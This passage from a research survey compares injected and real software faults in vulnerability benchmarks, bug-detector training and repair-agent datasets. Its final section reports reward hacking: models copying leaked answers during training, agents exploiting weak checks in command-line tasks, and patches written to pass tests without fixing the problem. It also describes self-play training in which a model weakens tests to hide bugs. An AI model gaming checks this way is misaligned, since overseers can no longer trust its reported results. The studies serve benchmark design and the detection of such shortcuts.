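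The result for injected flaws is a share of a known total, but nobody knows how many unknown flaws the projects contained, so the 25 that the systems found could be most of them or a small fraction. The repair rates are not directly comparable either, because the 68 percent is a share of all injected flaws, found or not, while the 48 percent is a share of only the unknown flaws that the systems found.

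The injected and unknown flaws also differed in difficulty. The organisers made sure that an input could trigger each injected flaw, and placed about half of them in fairly short changes. The unknown flaws had survived whatever testing the projects had already received. Several systems also stalled or crashed partway through the contest, so a missed flaw might mean only that the system had stopped working.

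### Recall against authenticity

A reused flaw has an authentic form, but a model may have been trained on its bug report, fix and corrected code. Nong and colleagues cite a study in which the coding assistant Copilot reproduced the original vulnerable code about a third of the time, and more often for older vulnerabilities. A model that recognises a flaw can find it without the analysis the test is meant to measure. Writing a new flaw avoids this problem, but its form then depends on what the writer considers a plausible mistake.

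*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that language models do better on vulnerabilities they may already have seen. Its agents turn entries in the CVE catalogue into runnable repair tasks, 190 of which form a benchmark. Nearly all of the ten models tested did worse on vulnerabilities published after the model's release than on those published before it.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the models' memory, because the mix of vulnerabilities also changed over time, with more of the later ones in AI tools. But the records of the models' work suggest that they were more familiar with the older projects, even if they had not memorised the fixes. Qwen3-Coder, for example, took an average of 6.4 steps to make its first successful edit on the earlier vulnerabilities and 10.3 on the later ones.

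Adding flaws by hand to well-known software therefore solves only part of the memorisation problem. A model cannot have memorised a flaw that an expert has just added to curl, but it may have learned curl's code well enough to navigate it quickly, or even to detect a line that differs from the published version. Using a little-known host program would reduce this advantage.

Nong and colleagues describe several other precautions. Some benchmark builders use private industrial code, some rewrite public code without changing what it does, and some use only vulnerabilities published after a model's training ended. Recent vulnerabilities are authentic and new to the model, but they stop being new once developers train the next one. Private flaws like Nullify's stay new for longer, provided nobody publishes them. Of 90 datasets where exposure in training was relevant, only five guarded against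 it in such ways.

### What a transplanted flaw leaves behind

Some attempts to rebuild a flaw leave out the original program. Luo and colleagues ran their system on 554 recent CVEs, and it reported success on 499. Human checkers rejected 187 of these. In 94 cases, the agents had written a mock-up of the vulnerable software instead of using the original. The real code was unavailable in 42 cases, but in others the agents had decided it was too complicated. Such a mock-up may have the right flaw, but it lacks the surrounding code that made the flaw hard to see.

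Forward-porting keeps the real program, but the restored bug is inconsistent with the rest of the project. The project's log still records the fix, its test suite may include a test for the bug, and later code may rely on the corrected behaviour. This hardly matters for a fuzzer, but an agent that can read the log could find the fix and see that somebody has undone it. A sandbox builder would therefore have to edit the history and the tests as well.

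Cotroneo and colleagues found that defects which escape testing are concentrated in old code that developers have changed often. A grafted flaw arrives in a new feature, which has no such history in the host program. GraftyVul's hosts were also demonstration and reference programs, not software in everyday use.

The reason for the mistake is harder to transplant. A programmer who believes that only trusted colleagues will call a service would probably build all of it with that in mind, with no login, no limits on request size and no password checks. A graft might reproduce only the missing password check, in otherwise careful code. The flaw would work just as well, but a reviewer might wonder why such a careful programmer made this one mistake. To avoid this, a builder can first decide what the imagined programmer misunderstood and then write the whole feature accordingly.

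### Grading realism

Nong and colleagues graded vulnerability datasets on a four-step scale. They assigned a grade to 92 of the 93 datasets they examined closely:

| Grade | What it covers | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Examples written by hand or from templates, not taken from real software | 18 |
| Injected or generated | Real code into which a rule, tool or model has inserted a flaw | 14 |
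| Mined or semi-real | Flaws from real projects, cut down to a function or file, or with imperfect labels | 35 |
| Real-world | Authentic flaws from real projects with their full context | 25 |

Juliet, a widely used collection of C and Java test programs from the US standards institute NIST, belongs to the lowest grade. Its makers wrote template programs for 118 known types of weakness, with data or control flowing through the flaw in a set way. Each program was written only to contain its flaw, so a tool doesn't have to find the flaw among thousands of lines of working code.

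LAVA is one grade higher because its host programs are real. By the same definition, GraftyVul would share that grade, although its flaws, unlike LAVA's, are modeled on real ones. The scale also combines the origin of a flaw with the amount of context around it. Of 41 datasets made up of code samples, 20 took their flaws from real projects or CVEs, but only three kept whole modules or repositories, and only two did both. Only one of the 41 earned the top grade, compared with 16 of the 24 datasets with runnable tests or exploits.

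The lower grades still supply much of the training data for vulnerability detectors.

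## Training on injected faults and testing on real ones

A model that learns to find or repair bugs needs thousands of examples, more than most collections of real faults contain, so developers often train on injected ones. This gives researchers another way to measure resemblance, without deciding in advance which features of a fault to compare. If the model handles new injected faults well but does badly on real ones, the two kinds presumably differ in some way that affects its performance.

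The reasoning holds only if nothing else changes between training and testing. In early work on bug detectors, something else usually did.

### Wrong faults and wrong proportions

A detector reads a piece of code and labels it faulty or sound. Recall is the share of faults it catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of injected faults but only 40 percent of real ones, and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound functions. Its results depend on both the kind of fault and the amount of sound code in the test:

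| Test set | Faults caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 injected faults, 1,000 sound functions | 900 | 50 | 90% | 94.7% |
| 1,000 real faults, 1,000 sound functions | 400 | 50 | 40% | 88.9% |
| 1,000 injected faults, 2,000,000 sound functions | 900 | 100,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 real faults, 2,000,000 sound functions | 400 | 100,000 | 40% | 0.4% |

Testing on real faults instead of injected ones mainly lowers recall. Adding correct code to the test set lowers only precision, and would do so even if the injected faults were exactly like real ones. We therefore can't conclude that a detector's training faults were unrealistic just because it raises many false alarms.

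In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) separately measured the effects of testing on real bugs and of adding more correct code to the test. They trained a language model for code to find places where a programmer had used the wrong variable, using equal numbers of correct functions and functions with randomly injected bugs. The model was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. When they replaced the injected bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, recall fell by 56 percent and precision by 7 percent. When they also added a large amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3 percent. They cite an estimate that, in practice, there is about one faulty program for every 2,000 correct ones.

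Some newer tests still leave out code without flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports precision above 99 percent for most of the language models tested. Every file in those results contained one to nine injected flaws, so the figure doesn't show how often the models would flag a file that had none.

He and colleagues then tried to repair their detector with a second round of training, in which faults were rare, as they are in real projects. In one version the faults in this round were real, and in another they were injected. The proportions were the same, so this comparison isolates the kind of fault. The test contained 336 real variable mix-ups among 61,539 sound functions. Their precision and recall figures work out to these counts:

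| Training | Real faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Injected faults, half the examples faulty | 119 | about 3,350 |
| The same, then rare injected faults | 21 | 38 |
| The same, then rare real faults | 46 | 25 |
| Rare real faults only | 0 | 0 |

Correcting the proportions removed nearly all the false alarms, but also most of the correct warnings. With the proportions correct, training the detector on real faults let it find more than twice as many bugs as training it on injected ones, with fewer false alarms. This is good evidence that swapping variables at random produces bugs that differ from real mix-ups in ways the detector could learn.

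The gap was wider for wrong operators. The detector found 216 of 491 real faults after a second round of training on real examples, and 29 after a second round on injected ones. But part of this gap arose because some matters of style were counted as real faults. When He and colleagues ran the finished detector on other projects and checked 100 of its operator warnings, only six were bugs. Another 80 were mostly breaches of convention, such as writing `== None` where Python programmers prefer `is None`. The detector had learned to flag them because its real training examples came from past code changes, which included such corrections.

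### Vulnerability detectors outside their own datasets

In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had already found a similar drop in the performance of security tools. They built a dataset of 18,169 functions from Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, and Debian, a Linux distribution, then tested four published detectors on it and on a second set of real code. The detectors' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were on average 73 percent lower than the published figures.

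VulDeePecker was trained on a mixture of artificial test programs and known vulnerabilities. Its precision fell from 86.9 percent to 11.1 percent when it was tested on the Chromium and Debian code. About 9.2 percent of the functions in that code were vulnerable, so flagging functions at random would have been nearly as precise.

Artificial training data can't fully explain the detectors' poor results on real code. When Chakraborty and colleagues retrained the detectors on real code, the average F1 score was still 54 percent below the published results. Devign had originally been trained only on real vulnerabilities from two other projects, yet its F1 score fell from 73 to 17 on the Chromium and Debian code. The proportion of vulnerable functions also fell, from 45 percent to 9 percent, which may account for part of the drop, but a detector trained on real faults can evidently still fail on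 unfamiliar real code.

Duplicate samples inflated some of the published scores. Several detectors simplified code before analyzing it, for example by replacing variable names with generic labels, which made many samples identical. After this step, between 62 and 69 percent of the samples in Juliet and two similar collections were duplicates, so a detector could score well on its own test set by memorizing training samples.

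Detectors also relied on incidental features. In one case, a detector correctly flagged a function but gave most weight to its opening lines rather than to the unsafe text-formatting calls further down. If such a feature happens to accompany the flaws in a dataset, the detector learns to spot the feature instead of the flaws.

Li, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, avoided the problem of proportions by building a test set, BenchVul, with equal numbers of vulnerable and repaired functions, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. BenchVul covers 25 types of weakness that the security organisation MITRE ranks as the most dangerous. They trained a small language model on each of several public datasets. The model trained on BigVul was 77.6 percent accurate on held-out BigVul examples and 51.9 percent accurate on BenchVul.

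BigVul's vulnerabilities come from the histories of real projects, so injected faults can't explain this drop. Errors in its labels are a more likely cause. Li and colleagues cite a finding that only 25 percent of its vulnerability fixes were valid, and after they removed whitespace, the "vulnerable" and "repaired" code was identical in 94 percent of BigVul's pairs.

Li and colleagues also built a cleaner training set from real code, which raised accuracy on BenchVul to 76.7 percent. They then added artificial flaws written by language models, 100 for each type of weakness, and accuracy rose to 87.4 percent. However, they had used the same generator to fill gaps in BenchVul, so the second increase is weaker evidence than it seems that artificial flaws can teach a model to find real ones.

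For example, the merged collection contained only 21 real cases of hard-coded passwords and keys. BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions of each type, so at least 29 of the 50 for this type must have come from the generator. Accuracy on this type rose from 60 to 83 percent, one of the larger gains. The model may have learned more about hard-coded passwords or more about how the generator writes them, and a separate score on the real cases would help distinguish the two.

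### Bugs made on request

Repair agents avoid the problem of proportions because they are told that a bug exists. They are usually tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers checked that each problem was solvable. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and passes if its repair satisfies a set of tests.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, made about 50,000 tasks of this kind from 128 other Python projects, keeping only changes that broke at least one existing test. They compared four ways of making the bugs. In the first, they asked a language model to add a bug to a function. In the second, they asked it to rewrite a function's body from only the first line and description, with no mention of bugs. In the third, a rule-based tool changed operators or removed conditions and loops. In the fourth,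 a language model undid real changes from the project's history.

For each method, a strong model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 1,000 bugs. Yang and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on 507 of the successful repairs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| How the bugs were made | Attempts that broke a test | Median lines edited | Real problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model asked for a bug | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% (±1.5) |
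| Language model rewrote the function | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% (±1.7) |
| Fixed rules | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% (±1.8) |
| Real changes undone | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% (±1.7) |

Bugs made on request gave the worst result, and the other three are too close to rank. The bugs in the rewritten functions are in a sense accidental, because the model was meant to write correct code and sometimes failed.

### Bugs made by accident

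Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *BugPilot*, using Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent in the same 128 projects. In one condition, they asked it for a subtle bug that would break an existing test and that nobody could reliably find just by reading the code. In the other, they asked it to invent and add a new feature without damaging what already worked. If the feature broke an existing test, they kept the result as an accidental bug. Otherwise, the agent kept changing the code until a test failed.

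A language model helped sort the bugs by type. Most of the requested bugs involved inconsistent stored data or an object that two parts of a program wrongly shared. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, in a distribution that Sonwane and colleagues found similar to that of real bugs.

The requested bugs may have been so narrow in range because of how the prompt was worded. It listed examples, including shared lists, global variables and changes deep inside nested data, and the agent produced much the same types. A prompt that listed common real bug types might have given a more realistic mix, as it did when GPT-4 imitated students' mistakes. The comparison with accidental bugs therefore applies only to bugs requested with this prompt, not to deliberate bugs in general.

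The bugs also differed in difficulty. Here are the repair rates for three models, all using the same agent software, in percent. R2E-Gym is a collection that other researchers made by undoing real code changes:

| Bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 66.9 | 65.7 | 29.3 |
| R2E-Gym | 63.5 | 68.7 | 32.8 |
| SWE-smith | 65.9 | 77.5 | 29.4 |
| Requested | 54.6 | 67.8 | 13.4 |
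| Accidental | 41.4 | 53.4 | 18.5 |

Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models, but GPT-4o did worse on the requested ones. Harder bugs also aren't necessarily more realistic. For Claude, SWE-smith's bugs were almost exactly as hard as the real ones, while the accidental bugs were much harder. Newer models show a similar gap. In *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3-Flash repaired 94 percent of the SWE-bench Verified problems but only 62 percent of the bugs that came from adding features to the same files.

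### Whether the accidental bugs are natural

The case for calling these bugs natural rests mainly on how they arose, since programmers often break old code while adding something new. But their size is far from typical of SWE-bench Verified:

| Bugs | Average tokens in the change | Files changed | Net lines added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 394 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| SWE-smith | 598 | 1.2 | −3.2 |
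| Requested | 435 | 1.3 | 12.4 |
| Accidental | 4,376 | 4.2 | 415.9 |

By this measure, the requested bugs are about as large as the real ones, and the accidental bugs are 11 times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it uses the size of the repair for SWE-bench Verified but the size of the whole feature in which the bug arose for the accidental bugs. A real programmer might also add 400 lines and get one wrong. It would be fairer to compare repairs with repairs, or the new features with the real changes that introduced the SWE-bench bugs.

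The amount of new code still matters for anyone planting such a bug. Like a grafted flaw, the fault arrives in a large piece of code with no edit history. And since the broken tests are older than the feature, an agent could probably pass them by deleting the feature, which a maintainer who wanted it would not accept.

Like SWE-smith's methods, both of BugPilot's also keep only bugs that break an existing test, and developers would normally catch such bugs before release. The tests that existed at the time missed most of the real problems in SWE-bench, and developers added or changed tests when they fixed those problems.

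Training provided some support for the accidental bugs. Sonwane and colleagues first trained a model with 32 billion parameters on 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs, after which it solved 49.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified. They then continued the training with about 1,200 more repairs of a single kind:

| Extra training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Requested bugs | 49.9% |
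| SWE-smith bugs | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym bugs | 50.7% |
| Accidental bugs | 51.9% |

Each figure is an average of three runs. The accidental bugs' lead over R2E-Gym is 1.2 percentage points, or six problems out of 500. The same extra training slightly lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score, from 41.1 to 40.4 percent. Reinforcement learning on the accidental bugs, which rewards the model for each successful repair, worked better, raising the two models' scores to 52.4 and 42.2 percent. Combining accidental bugs with the older collections gave the best results, 54.6 and 45.3 percent.

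The accidental bugs showed no visible advantage on real problems that span several files, where the gain should be clearest if it came from the bugs themselves spanning several files. Extra training on SWE-smith bugs gave a slightly higher score than extra training on accidental bugs, both on the 40 multi-file problems (2.5 percent against 1.7) and on 45 problems that an expert judged would take more than an hour (15.6 against 14.1). Each difference amounts to less than one problem, which is too small to show that SWE-smith bugs are better.

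### Removing code and using history

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model by having it make bugs and repair them. The model explores a project, works out how to run the tests, and injects a bug. It also removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, so that the altered project resembles one whose tests missed a real fault. It then tries to repair the bug, using the original tests as its description of what the code should do.

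The reward for making a bug depends on *s*, the share of repair attempts that succeed. An invalid bug earns −1, a valid one that the model always or never repairs earns −0.8, and any other earns 1 − 1.8*s*. A bug that the model repairs one time in eight earns 0.775, while one that it repairs half the time earns 0.1. The formula rewards bugs that are difficult but solvable, whether or not they are realistic.

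Wei and colleagues compared three ways of instructing a model to make bugs. A plain request worked worst, because the model tended to make trivial one-line changes such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`. Telling the model to remove substantial pieces of code while keeping the project runnable worked better. Mixing such removals with bugs made by reversing selected changes from the project's history worked best.

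During training, the model's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on a harder set of real problems, SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout, it scored higher than the same model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The steady supply of new bugs seems to have mattered, because a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier runs improved less. The reward for difficulty made very little difference, since the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues rewarded every valid bug equally.

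### Better training data may not be more realistic data

Sonwane and colleagues suggest that their accidental bugs trained the model better because they were closer to the bugs people make. The self-play results show that this doesn't follow, because less natural bugs can also be useful for training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that bugs made by removing code are less natural than real ones, since working projects don't usually have large unwritten parts. But the removals taught the model more than small changes to existing lines did, probably because it had to understand the surrounding code to reconstruct what was missing.

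Other experiments also show that injected bugs can be useful for training without closely resembling real ones. In the SWE-smith comparison, bugs made by fixed rules trained the small model about as well as bugs made by undoing real changes, even though standard mutation rules reproduce few real bug fixes. *SWE-Hub* (2026) argues that trivial mutations, such as a flipped comparison, teach an agent little, but SWE-smith's rules also removed whole conditions and loops. When He and colleagues trained their variable detector on 626 real faults alone, it labelled every function correct. It needed the large supply of injected faults to learn anything, even though they imitated real faults imperfectly.

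Difficulty also doesn't explain why some bugs are better for training than others, at least for small models. Yang and colleagues made four training sets of increasing difficulty, each with 500 successful repairs. Models trained on these sets solved 12.4, 10.8, 13.6 and 12.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, respectively. The requested bugs in BugPilot were harder than SWE-smith's but gave no improvement.

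Poor transfer from injected to real faults is better evidence about realism than good training results are, if the proportions of faults and the labels are sound. He and colleagues' comparison of rare injected faults with rare real ones comes closest to meeting those conditions. But it covers only random swaps and a detector from 2022, and a stronger model might learn to ignore the features that misled that detector.

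Simply asking a model for a bug did worst in all three studies of repair agents that tried it, which is the most useful result for someone planting a fault. This doesn't prove that requested bugs are the least realistic, but two of their weaknesses, one-line changes and a narrow range of types, are easy to see and avoid. Someone planting a fault could instead have a model rewrite an existing function from its description several times, and look for an accidental mistake that the project's own tests miss.

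## How hard injected faults are for model reviewers and repair agents

Training results show only indirectly how hard a fault is. A more direct test is to give the same models real and injected faults and count how many of each they miss. The test is fair only if the two sets of code are otherwise alike.

In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) asked five language models to review 100 code changes with injected bugs and 50 taken from real bug fixes. The best model's F1 score was 0.847 on the injected bugs and 0.066 on the real ones. But the median change was 5 lines long in the injected set and 117 in the real set. Every change under 10 lines had an injected bug, and every change over 50 lines was real. Only ten changes fell in between, and two of those were real. Kumar and colleagues also counted every passage altered by a real fix as the location of a bug, although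 some fixes included unrelated tidying. The gap in scores could come from the size of the changes or from bad labels as easily as from the origin of the bugs.

Stronger models do much better on real bugs. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings of Claude Opus 5 covered 79.6 percent of the bugs that people caught before merging a change and 64.2 percent of those they found only afterwards.

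### The same hardware designs with two kinds of fault

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) made the cleanest comparison so far by holding the design constant. Hardware engineers use languages such as Verilog to describe circuits at the register-transfer level (RTL). Twelve models each received a specification and one Verilog module, and had to judge whether the module met the specification without running it.

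For 42 designs, Mahmud had a correct module, a mutant of it, and a faulty module that a language model had written while trying to meet the same specification. Mahmud calls the last kind real bugs. The reviewers missed these about three times as often:

| Reviewers | Real bugs missed | Mutants missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 42 | 4 of 42 |
| The other 11 models | 19 of 462 | 5 of 462 |
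| All 12 | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |

Ten of the 12 models missed more real bugs than mutants. Llama accounts for a third of the missed real bugs, but the gap remains without it. The differences for individual models were small, and no model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the two sets after correcting for the number of tests. The pooled difference is significant (p < 0.001), but that test treats the 504 verdicts as independent. All 12 models reviewed the same 42 bugs, so a few difficult bugs could account for many of the misses.

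In the full benchmark of 114 designs, 97 of the faulty modules were failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models, and engineers planted the other 17 by hand. A model's failed attempt is an accident, so it is closer to a real fault than a mutant is. But none of these bugs was a person's accidental mistake, so we can't tell from the experiment how often reviewers miss the mistakes human programmers make by accident.

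Mahmud suggests that mutants are easier to spot because a swapped operator is one visible token in otherwise correct code, whereas a model's bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. The reviewers still missed ten of a larger set of 50 mutants, and in six of those ten the mutation had swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression.

Reviewers rejected correct modules far more often than they missed bugs, 325 times compared with 59 across the 114 designs. A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every fault, whatever its origin. GPT-4.1 rejected 59 percent of the correct modules and missed only one real bug and one mutant on the 42 matched designs, so its results are weak evidence of which kind is harder to catch. It also sometimes rejected a buggy module for the wrong reason. In one module with the wrong kind of reset, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both objected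 to legal syntax and never mentioned the reset.

### Six bugs that were not bugs

Mahmud began with 120 designs and labelled a module faulty if it failed the design's tests in a simulator. Six of the modules that failed only a few checks turned out to have correct logic. Three contained an explicit delay, which made their output lag behind the test's clock. The other three differed from the reference only at the start of the simulation. One of these copied its input to its output, but the simulator did not perform the copy at time zero, so 2 of 100 checks failed. Because the benchmark labelled this module faulty, it marked all 12 reviewers wrong for judging it correct.

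These six modules accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that the reviewers had apparently missed. They also inflated the miss rate for bugs from a fine-tuned model, which seemed to be 30 to 50 percent for most reviewers. That model produced ten of the faulty modules, including the three with delays, so a reviewer that judged those three correctly appeared to miss at least 30 percent of its bugs. Once Mahmud removed those three, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of the model's remaining bugs.

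The matched comparison excludes the six modules, although two of their designs also had mutants. Including those two could have added up to 24 false misses to the 28 misses on real bugs, and none to the misses on mutants. Wrong labels can make real faults look harder than they are in any study that compares them with injected faults, because the injected change is known, while the label on a real fault often depends on a failed test or a commit message.

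Labels can also be wrong about the code around an injected fault. Pushkar and colleagues note that their benchmark counts correct reports of pre-existing bugs in the host program as false alarms.

Repair rates also may not show how hard a fault was to find, because a model can evidently "repair" a small module by rewriting it from the specification without finding the fault. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) used the collection that supplied most of Mahmud's bugs and gave six models the specification with and without the faulty code. Leaving out the faulty code changed the success rate by −8.5 to +18.3 percentage points, depending on the model.

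### Injecting faults into machine-learning code

Rewriting everything is less practical in a repository with many files. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent machine-learning repositories that worked and told it to introduce plausible bugs wherever they fitted, with no list of bug types. A budget set how many files, separate passages and lines the agent had to change.

Scripts then ran the altered program and accepted the change if the program crashed or its score worsened by more than three standard deviations of normal run-to-run variation. Otherwise, the agent received feedback and tried again, up to five times.

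This shows only that something in the change does damage. To find out what, a second agent first undid the edits one at a time, starting with the most suspicious, until the original score returned. It then applied each edit alone to the clean repository and ran the program again. Of the 364 edits in the first version of the benchmark, 97 (27%) had no material effect on the test score. Counting these as missed bugs would have understated the ability of an agent that left them alone. However, two edits that do harm only in combination will both look harmless when tested singly.

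### What realism ratings can support

Wu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to rate each fault from 1 to 5 on how plausibly a competent engineer could have introduced it by accident. It gave nearly half of them a 4 or 5. A machine-learning practitioner then rated 30 randomly chosen faults without seeing the model's scores, and found 27 plausible. The practitioner's and the model's ratings also fell in the same broad band for 27 of the 30.

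One fault at the top of the scale involved a network that behaves differently in training and evaluation. The code should switch the network to training mode before every pass through the data, but the faulty version did so only before the first. After the first evaluation, the network stayed in evaluation mode for the remaining 44 of 45 passes. The mistake is easy to make, and it doesn't stop the program from running.

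Ratings like these are good enough to filter out obviously contrived faults. The practitioner accepted 27 of 30 faults, so the share they would accept in general is probably between 73 and 98 percent. But one person's ratings can't show how much experts disagree, and a model judge may have the same biases as the injecting model about which mistakes are typical. A plausible fault may also be rare in practice. The biggest gap is that neither rater scored any real faults, so the scores have no baseline.

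In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (Keramati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), two annotators rated 401 faulty programs, about half by students and half by Claude Sonnet 4, without knowing which were which. They took 83.7 percent of the model's programs for students' work and rated the model's errors more plausible than the students' own, with averages of 4.27 and 3.78 on a five-point scale. Clean, textbook mistakes scored higher on this scale, while real students often make several muddled ones at once, so a high plausibility rating can mean that a fault is tidier than real ones.

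Asking people to tell real bugs from injected ones avoids this difficulty. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 Python programmers made 377 such judgments and were right 55 percent of the time. They recognised 65 percent of the real bugs and 45 percent of the injected ones, partly because they called 60 percent of all the bugs real. They also read a model-written description of each bug, which may have made the two kinds seem more alike. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably pick out its injected bugs. Such results are better evidence of resemblance than ratings, but they cover only what a person notices in a short inspection.

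### Tells in the text of model-written bugs

Claude Opus 5 gave the lowest rating to 21 of the 364 edits in BuggyMLE. Wu and colleagues describe these as overt sabotage. In the examples they print, the injecting agent damages the code and adds a comment that justifies the change with an invented fact about the dataset or a library. A suspicious reader can check the dataset and find the comment is false.

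Many of the better faults also came with a comment justifying them, including 47 percent of those in text-processing tasks. A programmer with a mistaken belief might write such a comment, but people rarely defend their oversights in writing because they don't know they have made them. A repository where many faults had justifying comments would therefore look odd.

Earlier model-written bugs contained more obvious signs that they were artificial. DebugBench is a collection of programming-contest solutions into which GPT-4 inserted bugs. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, found in it a variable called `unclosedString` with a value that began "bug introduction", an expression with the word "bug" in the middle, and the comment "Here is the bug". Of DebugBench's 1,414 faulty Python programs, 832 were not valid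 Python. DebugBench includes syntax errors by design, but such faults don't survive in working software.

Szalontai and colleagues trained a model to add bugs to programs, using 10,310 pairs of similar contest entries. Each pair had one rejected and one accepted entry by the same person. The model learned to write a diff, which marks the lines to delete and insert, instead of the whole faulty program. This made it less likely to return the program unchanged. The researchers discarded any result that was invalid Python, passed all the tests, or differed too much from the original.

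A prompt can also remove some signs that a bug was injected. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 and a smaller open model to inject exactly one bug and to add no comments or formatting changes. This removes the most obvious signs but not subtler ones. Pushkar and colleagues warn that injected code may differ abruptly in style from the code around it, and that a model could learn to spot the change of style instead of the flaw. A one-token edit doesn't introduce a new style, but if every injected fault is a flipped operator, a reviewer can find the faults by checking only the operators.

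### Hard faults are not always realistic

Wu and colleagues found that agents repaired the more realistic faults less often. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16 percent of the faults rated 4 or 5 for realism, compared with 27 to 28 percent of the rest. The gap also appeared within repositories that contained both kinds. In those with ten bugs, Sonnet removed 12 of 93 highly rated faults and 29 of 104 others. All ten models they compared in this way removed a smaller share of the highly rated faults.

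This doesn't establish that realism makes a fault hard. Many of the highly rated faults were legitimate design choices that suited the dataset badly, such as discarding too many examples of one class. Nothing in their code looks wrong, which would both raise a judge's rating and make the fault difficult to find. A persuasive comment could have the same two effects.

Some faults were also hard to repair because the damage did not show in the scores agents could measure. Agents could score a program on validation data, but the benchmark graded it on separate test data. One off-by-one error in the labels left the validation score at 0.953 but cut the test score to 0.017. Every model repaired such silent faults less often than visible ones. If the realistic faults were more often silent, that could explain part of the gap.

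An unrealistic fault can still be hard to find if it is well hidden. In one repository, the injected code added random noise to the finished predictions just before submitting them, without changing the validation score. No engineer would do that by accident. A small model spent 43 turns adjusting other settings and never opened the file that contained the fault, while a version trained on such repairs found it within six turns.

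Difficulty can also come from the number of bugs. Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 95 percent of the repositories with one bug, but only 9 percent of those with 23 to 60 bugs, which had about twice as much code. In a Tricky² trial with 135 programs, a model repaired those with both a human and an injected bug less often than those with only one kind. Granger and colleagues attribute this to interactions between the bugs, but the rate could be lower even without interactions because both bugs need repair. A model that fixed each bug half the time, independently, would fix both a quarter of the time.

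For the same reason, lower repair scores don't prove that a collection is realistic. Szalontai and colleagues tested 13 models on their own bugs, and the models did worse than on older benchmarks, which shows that the new bugs were harder. BugPilot's accidental bugs were also harder for Claude than real bugs.

A study has to measure difficulty and realism separately to tell them apart. RTLReviewBench compares the difficulty of accidental and injected faults on the same designs, but its results don't show whether the accidental ones were harder because of their origin or because they involved larger code differences. BuggyMLE measures both difficulty and realism, but only for injected faults, and its realism ratings may partly reflect difficulty.

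Chen and colleagues measured realism by people's preferences and difficulty by repair rates. People preferred bugs from models that learned to reverse real fixes over bugs that a model inserted on request. The preferred bugs were also nearly as hard to repair as tasks that human experts designed.

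## Planted and naturally occurring shortcuts in agent sandboxes

Sandbox builders can plant shortcuts just as they plant bugs. As with mutants, the question is whether an agent's behaviour on a planted shortcut predicts its behaviour on one that got there by accident.

### Shortcuts nobody planted

Some accidental shortcuts are answers left where the agent can find them. For example, when builders restore an old bug, the project's version history may still contain the fix. Copies of the finished code can also remain in build folders and package caches.

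In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of leak while training and testing coding models. In one early training run, the model took answers from leaked code in 12 percent of its attempts at feature-writing tasks, and in 43 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure is high partly because the model rarely succeeded without leaked code. In a preliminary trial, another model failed all eight attempts at 83 percent of these tasks. After finding the leaks, the researchers removed them.

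Other shortcuts come from weak tests. If a test checks only one input, code that handles only that input will pass. An agent can take this kind of shortcut without noticing if it writes an incomplete fix and stops when the tests pass, so it is hard to call that cheating.

### What tasks permit and what agents do

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks for shortcuts, which are ways to pass a task's check without solving it as intended. They told agents to look for shortcuts and ran more than 40,000 trials. A language model sorted the results, and the researchers ran further trials on the 395 most promising tasks. They confirmed shortcuts in 331 tasks, or 18 percent of the 1,860.

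That figure measures how many tasks an agent can cheat on when it is trying to. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task without cheating in 42 percent of its second-round attempts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 2 percent.

The count also depends on the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models for patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problem. Rajan then ran each passing patch beside the correct fix and compared their behaviour:

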